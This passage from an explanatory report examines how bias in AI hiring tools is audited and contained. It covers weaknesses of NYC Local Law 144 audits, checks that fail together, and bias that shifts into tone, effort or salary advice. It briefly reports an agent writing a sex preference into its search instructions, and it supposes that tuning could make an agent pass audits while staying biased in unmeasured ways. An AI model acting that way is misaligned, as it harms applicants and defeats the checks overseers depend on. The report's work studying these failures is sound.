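Most employers don't publish this kind of data, so outsiders can't tell whether their constraints work. New York City tried to change that with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public.

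An independent auditor has to calculate selection ratios, which the law calls impact ratios, by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that an auditor can do this without knowing who was qualified. But equal ratios don't show that the tool judged people correctly.

New York City's AI hiring law sets no ratio at which a tool fails its bias audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not oblige employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule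 human judgement. An employer whose recruiters confirm every ranking could therefore decide it is exempt. Yet participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were free to ignore a moderately biased AI and still reproduced its bias almost exactly.

A Cornell University report found that only 18 of 391 employers had published audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use AI hiring tools or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this uncertainty. It also avoids the law's term "bias audit" because the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender.

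In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. An unbiased tool can also produce a ratio this low by chance, especially when groups are small. Suppose every group has a true selection rate of 20%. A group with 50 applicants has a 19% chance of an observed rate below 16% (four-fifths of 20%), and an audit with five such groups has a 65% chance that at least one falls below it. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, which involve more and smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone.

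The audits could also have missed real disparities, because 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a_app people from a group applied, a_sel of them were successful, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

a_sel/(a_app + x) and (a_sel + x)/(a_app + x)

Suppose 200 applicants are known to belong to group B and 40 of them advance, a recorded rate of 20%. If the group of another 100 applicants is unknown, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 47%. If group A's rate is 20%, the reported ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 1.0, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.67. Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown group, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths in this worst case. Under the milder assumption that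 the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the people whose treatment is hardest to measure may be missing from the audit. Auditors may pool data from several employers, which can hide the results of the employer that publishes the audit. When there isn't enough real data, they may use test data instead. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which would favor no group regardless of what the tool does.

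For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and 50 from each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and they are all from group A, nobody from group B gets an interview.

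*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process. This matters because each part can pass while the whole process fails, as in the four-stage example.

Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper summarises the state comptroller's review of the city's work up to June 2025. The department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

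These audits are therefore poor evidence about whether employers have contained bias. Nobody can currently tell whether a change in a tool's ratios between two years reflects a new version of the tool or different applicants. Better records would help, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public archive, identifiers that include the tool's version, and the dates of the data.

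### Checks that fail together

Employers can add more checks to catch what each one misses. Suppose a hiring agent has three, and each misses 10% of biased decisions. If the checks fail independently, a biased decision gets past all three with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Out of 1,000 biased decisions, one slips through. Now suppose that half of each check's misses have the same cause. For example, a guard model, a recruiter and an auditor may all rely on a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification. This alone lets 5% of biased decisions past all three checks. The separate misses add very little:

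5% + 95% × (5/95)³ ≈ 5.01%

About 50 biased decisions in 1,000 now get past all three checks, instead of one. When safeguards fail together for the same reason, engineers call it common-cause failure. A fourth check that relied on the same summary would also miss those 50. Reducing the overlap would help much more than adding that check. If a tenth of each check's misses had a shared cause instead of half, about 11 in 1,000 would get past all three.

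Replacing one model with another may not reduce shared errors much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Giving each check different evidence is more promising. A recruiter can read the original application, a program can compare the agent's decisions on matched copies of it, and an auditor can look at totals for each group. These checks still share some weaknesses. For example, all of them may accept the employer's definition of "qualified" even if it is biased.

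An employer can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by planting biased decisions and counting how many get past each check and how many get past all three. Multiplying the three separate miss rates gives the combined rate only if the checks miss independently, which is what the employer needs to test. To show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, the employer would need to plant about 3,000 biased decisions and have at least one check catch each of them. The result would still cover only the kinds of bias that someone thought to plant.

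### Channels that constraints leave open

Most fairness constraints apply to the final decision, such as who gets an interview. An agent also writes messages, gathers information and gives advice, and it can treat groups differently in all of these tasks even when it selects them for interviews at equal rates.

| Channel | How group B could lose out | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The agent sends its members colder or more hesitant messages | Comparing messages for matched applications |
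| Effort | The agent asks applicants from group A about gaps in their files but rejects those from group B without asking | Counting questions and searches per applicant |
| Advice | The agent suggests lower salaries or less senior jobs | Comparing suggestions for matched applications |
| Candidates never put forward | The agent's search leaves out suitable people | Comparing the search results with everyone available |

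There is some evidence for most of these. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* found differences in tone that refusal rates didn't show. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated slightly higher salaries for male versions of a résumé. If an agent used such estimates to make offers, a 2% difference on a salary of $80,000 would cost a woman $1,600 a year, and every measure of selection could still show no bias. There is less evidence on effort, but an employer could easily collect it because the agent's software already logs its tool calls.

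The most serious gap in containment is the candidates an agent never puts forward, because they are also missing from the data. Cano and colleagues' shields treat the disparity as zero if nobody from one group applies, since there is no second rate to compare. An agent whose search found no one from group B would therefore meet any limit on the disparity. The memory experiment by Gharat and colleagues suggests that this risk is real, since their agent wrote a preference for one sex into most of its search instructions.

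It is harder to say whether a constraint on one channel pushes bias into another. An agent that never learns that software overrides some of its decisions has no reason to change its behaviour. But bias could move if the agent learns from the overrides, or if developers keep adjusting its instructions until an audit looks good. The developers would then be selecting any version that passes the audit, including versions that are biased in ways the audit doesn't measure.

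In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues warned that a conventional classifier can satisfy a limit for each protected characteristic and still be unfair to combinations of them. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of Black men and white women but only 10% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts 20% of each race and 20% of each sex, so there is no gap by race or by sex. Yet Black women are a third as likely to be accepted as white women.

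The fairness shields probably met their limit on the credit data by rejecting nearly everyone. The limit allowed this because it didn't cover how many qualified people got a loan.

Neither example shows a language model's bias moving from decisions into tone or effort. To test for this directly, researchers could tune a hiring agent until its selection rates were equal across groups, then compare its messages, questions and salary suggestions with those from before the tuning. Without such results, the shift is only a reasonable suspicion. An employer can guard against it by withholding some measures, such as tone scores, from the people who tune the agent, so that they can't tune it to score well on them.

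### What a proof about the software can establish

Every guarantee by construction assumes that the software works as its designers intended. If a redaction program crashes on an unusual file and the system falls back on the original, the model still receives the unredacted name. Programmers can rule out faults like this with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most software.

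In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Existing tests fed unusual inputs to the libraries at 239 entry points to see if anything broke. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the compiled test programs would finish normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions, for any input under 64 MB. A separate program checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also patched bugs.

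The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should therefore stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved. The proofs need no outside review, but people still have to check the definitions and the model of the machine.

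Proving that a redaction program runs without crashing does not show that it protects applicants from bias, because a program that returned every application unchanged could also run without crashing. To be useful to applicants, a proof would have to cover a property such as "no rejection goes out without a recruiter's recorded approval" or "the final gap is never more than 0.1". These properties are precise enough to prove, and enforcement software could become much more trustworthy if proofs were easier to produce.

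No proof can show that the property is the right one. Software could be proven to apply the earlier rule about continuous employment, but the rule would still disadvantage people who have cared for children, and the employer would still have to defend it. In Yu and colleagues' telecom example, a model turned a billing policy into nearly its opposite, and software could be proven to follow that version too. Keles expects the parts of software closest to users to be the hardest to verify, because nobody can write down a single notion of correctness for them. Fairness has the same difficulty, since the four targets in the skills-test example were all precise but led to different decisions.

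### Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters. A model can't detect from a request for a marketing email whether a criminal will use it to steal passwords, because the harm depends on who sends the email and what they attach. This is a reason for developers not to concentrate on the model, even if external constraints leave some channels open and have no proof of fairness.

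Their essay is mostly about deliberate misuse, but the point also applies to bias. Whether a biased score keeps someone from getting an interview depends on the employer's cutoff, as in the example of the scores of 78 and 74, and nobody can learn that cutoff by examining the model.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, goes further. It examines systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures, including tools for hiring, lending and criminal justice. The paper lists seven flaws that such systems tend to share. For instance, they predict something measurable, such as an arrest, instead of what matters, such as a crime. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict, and the people affected can rarely contest a decision. Because these flaws are so common, the paper argues that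 such systems should be considered illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid the flaws.

The limits of constraints are a reason to make models themselves less biased. Karvonen and Marks's edit inside the model handled clues that deleting names would have missed, and both human reviewers and fairness shields did better when they started from less biased recommendations. A less biased model should also help in channels such as tone, where nobody has built a constraint.

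Someone can accept that harm depends on context and still want a model that causes less of it in most contexts, so these positions conflict less than they appear to. The main disagreement about models is whether an improvement carries over to untested situations. The evidence is mixed. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, anti-bias instructions failed once the prompts became realistic, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The internal edit kept working, which supports the other side, although only for race and sex. If such edits held across many employers' prompts and many kinds of bias, there would be less need for constraints.

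Improving the model would not fully answer the objection in *Against Predictive Optimization*. A model that perfectly predicted biased managers' ratings would reproduce their bias, and constraints that faithfully enforced its predictions would not remove it. The objection applies most strongly when an agent ranks qualified people by how well they might perform. It doesn't apply when an agent checks whether an applicant holds a nursing licence, because that check doesn't predict anyone's future.

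The counterargument is that recruiters make predictions too. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had biases of their own, and most of those with an AI would have earned more by following it. Having a person decide instead of a machine doesn't by itself make the decision fairer or more accurate. But different recruiters make different mistakes, while one model used by many employers can lead all of them to reject the same person.

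The two sides disagree here because they compare a constrained agent with different alternatives. Defenders of containment compare it with the recruiters it would replace, while critics compare it with processes that don't rank people by predicted performance, such as a lottery among everyone who meets the written requirements. An employer with 600 suitable applicants and 100 places could try the agent, the recruiters and a lottery on similar vacancies, then compare how many people each method hired from each group, how much changing applicants' names affected the results, and how well the people hired performed. The lottery would be especially informative because it would give places to people whom both the agent and the recruiters would have turned down.
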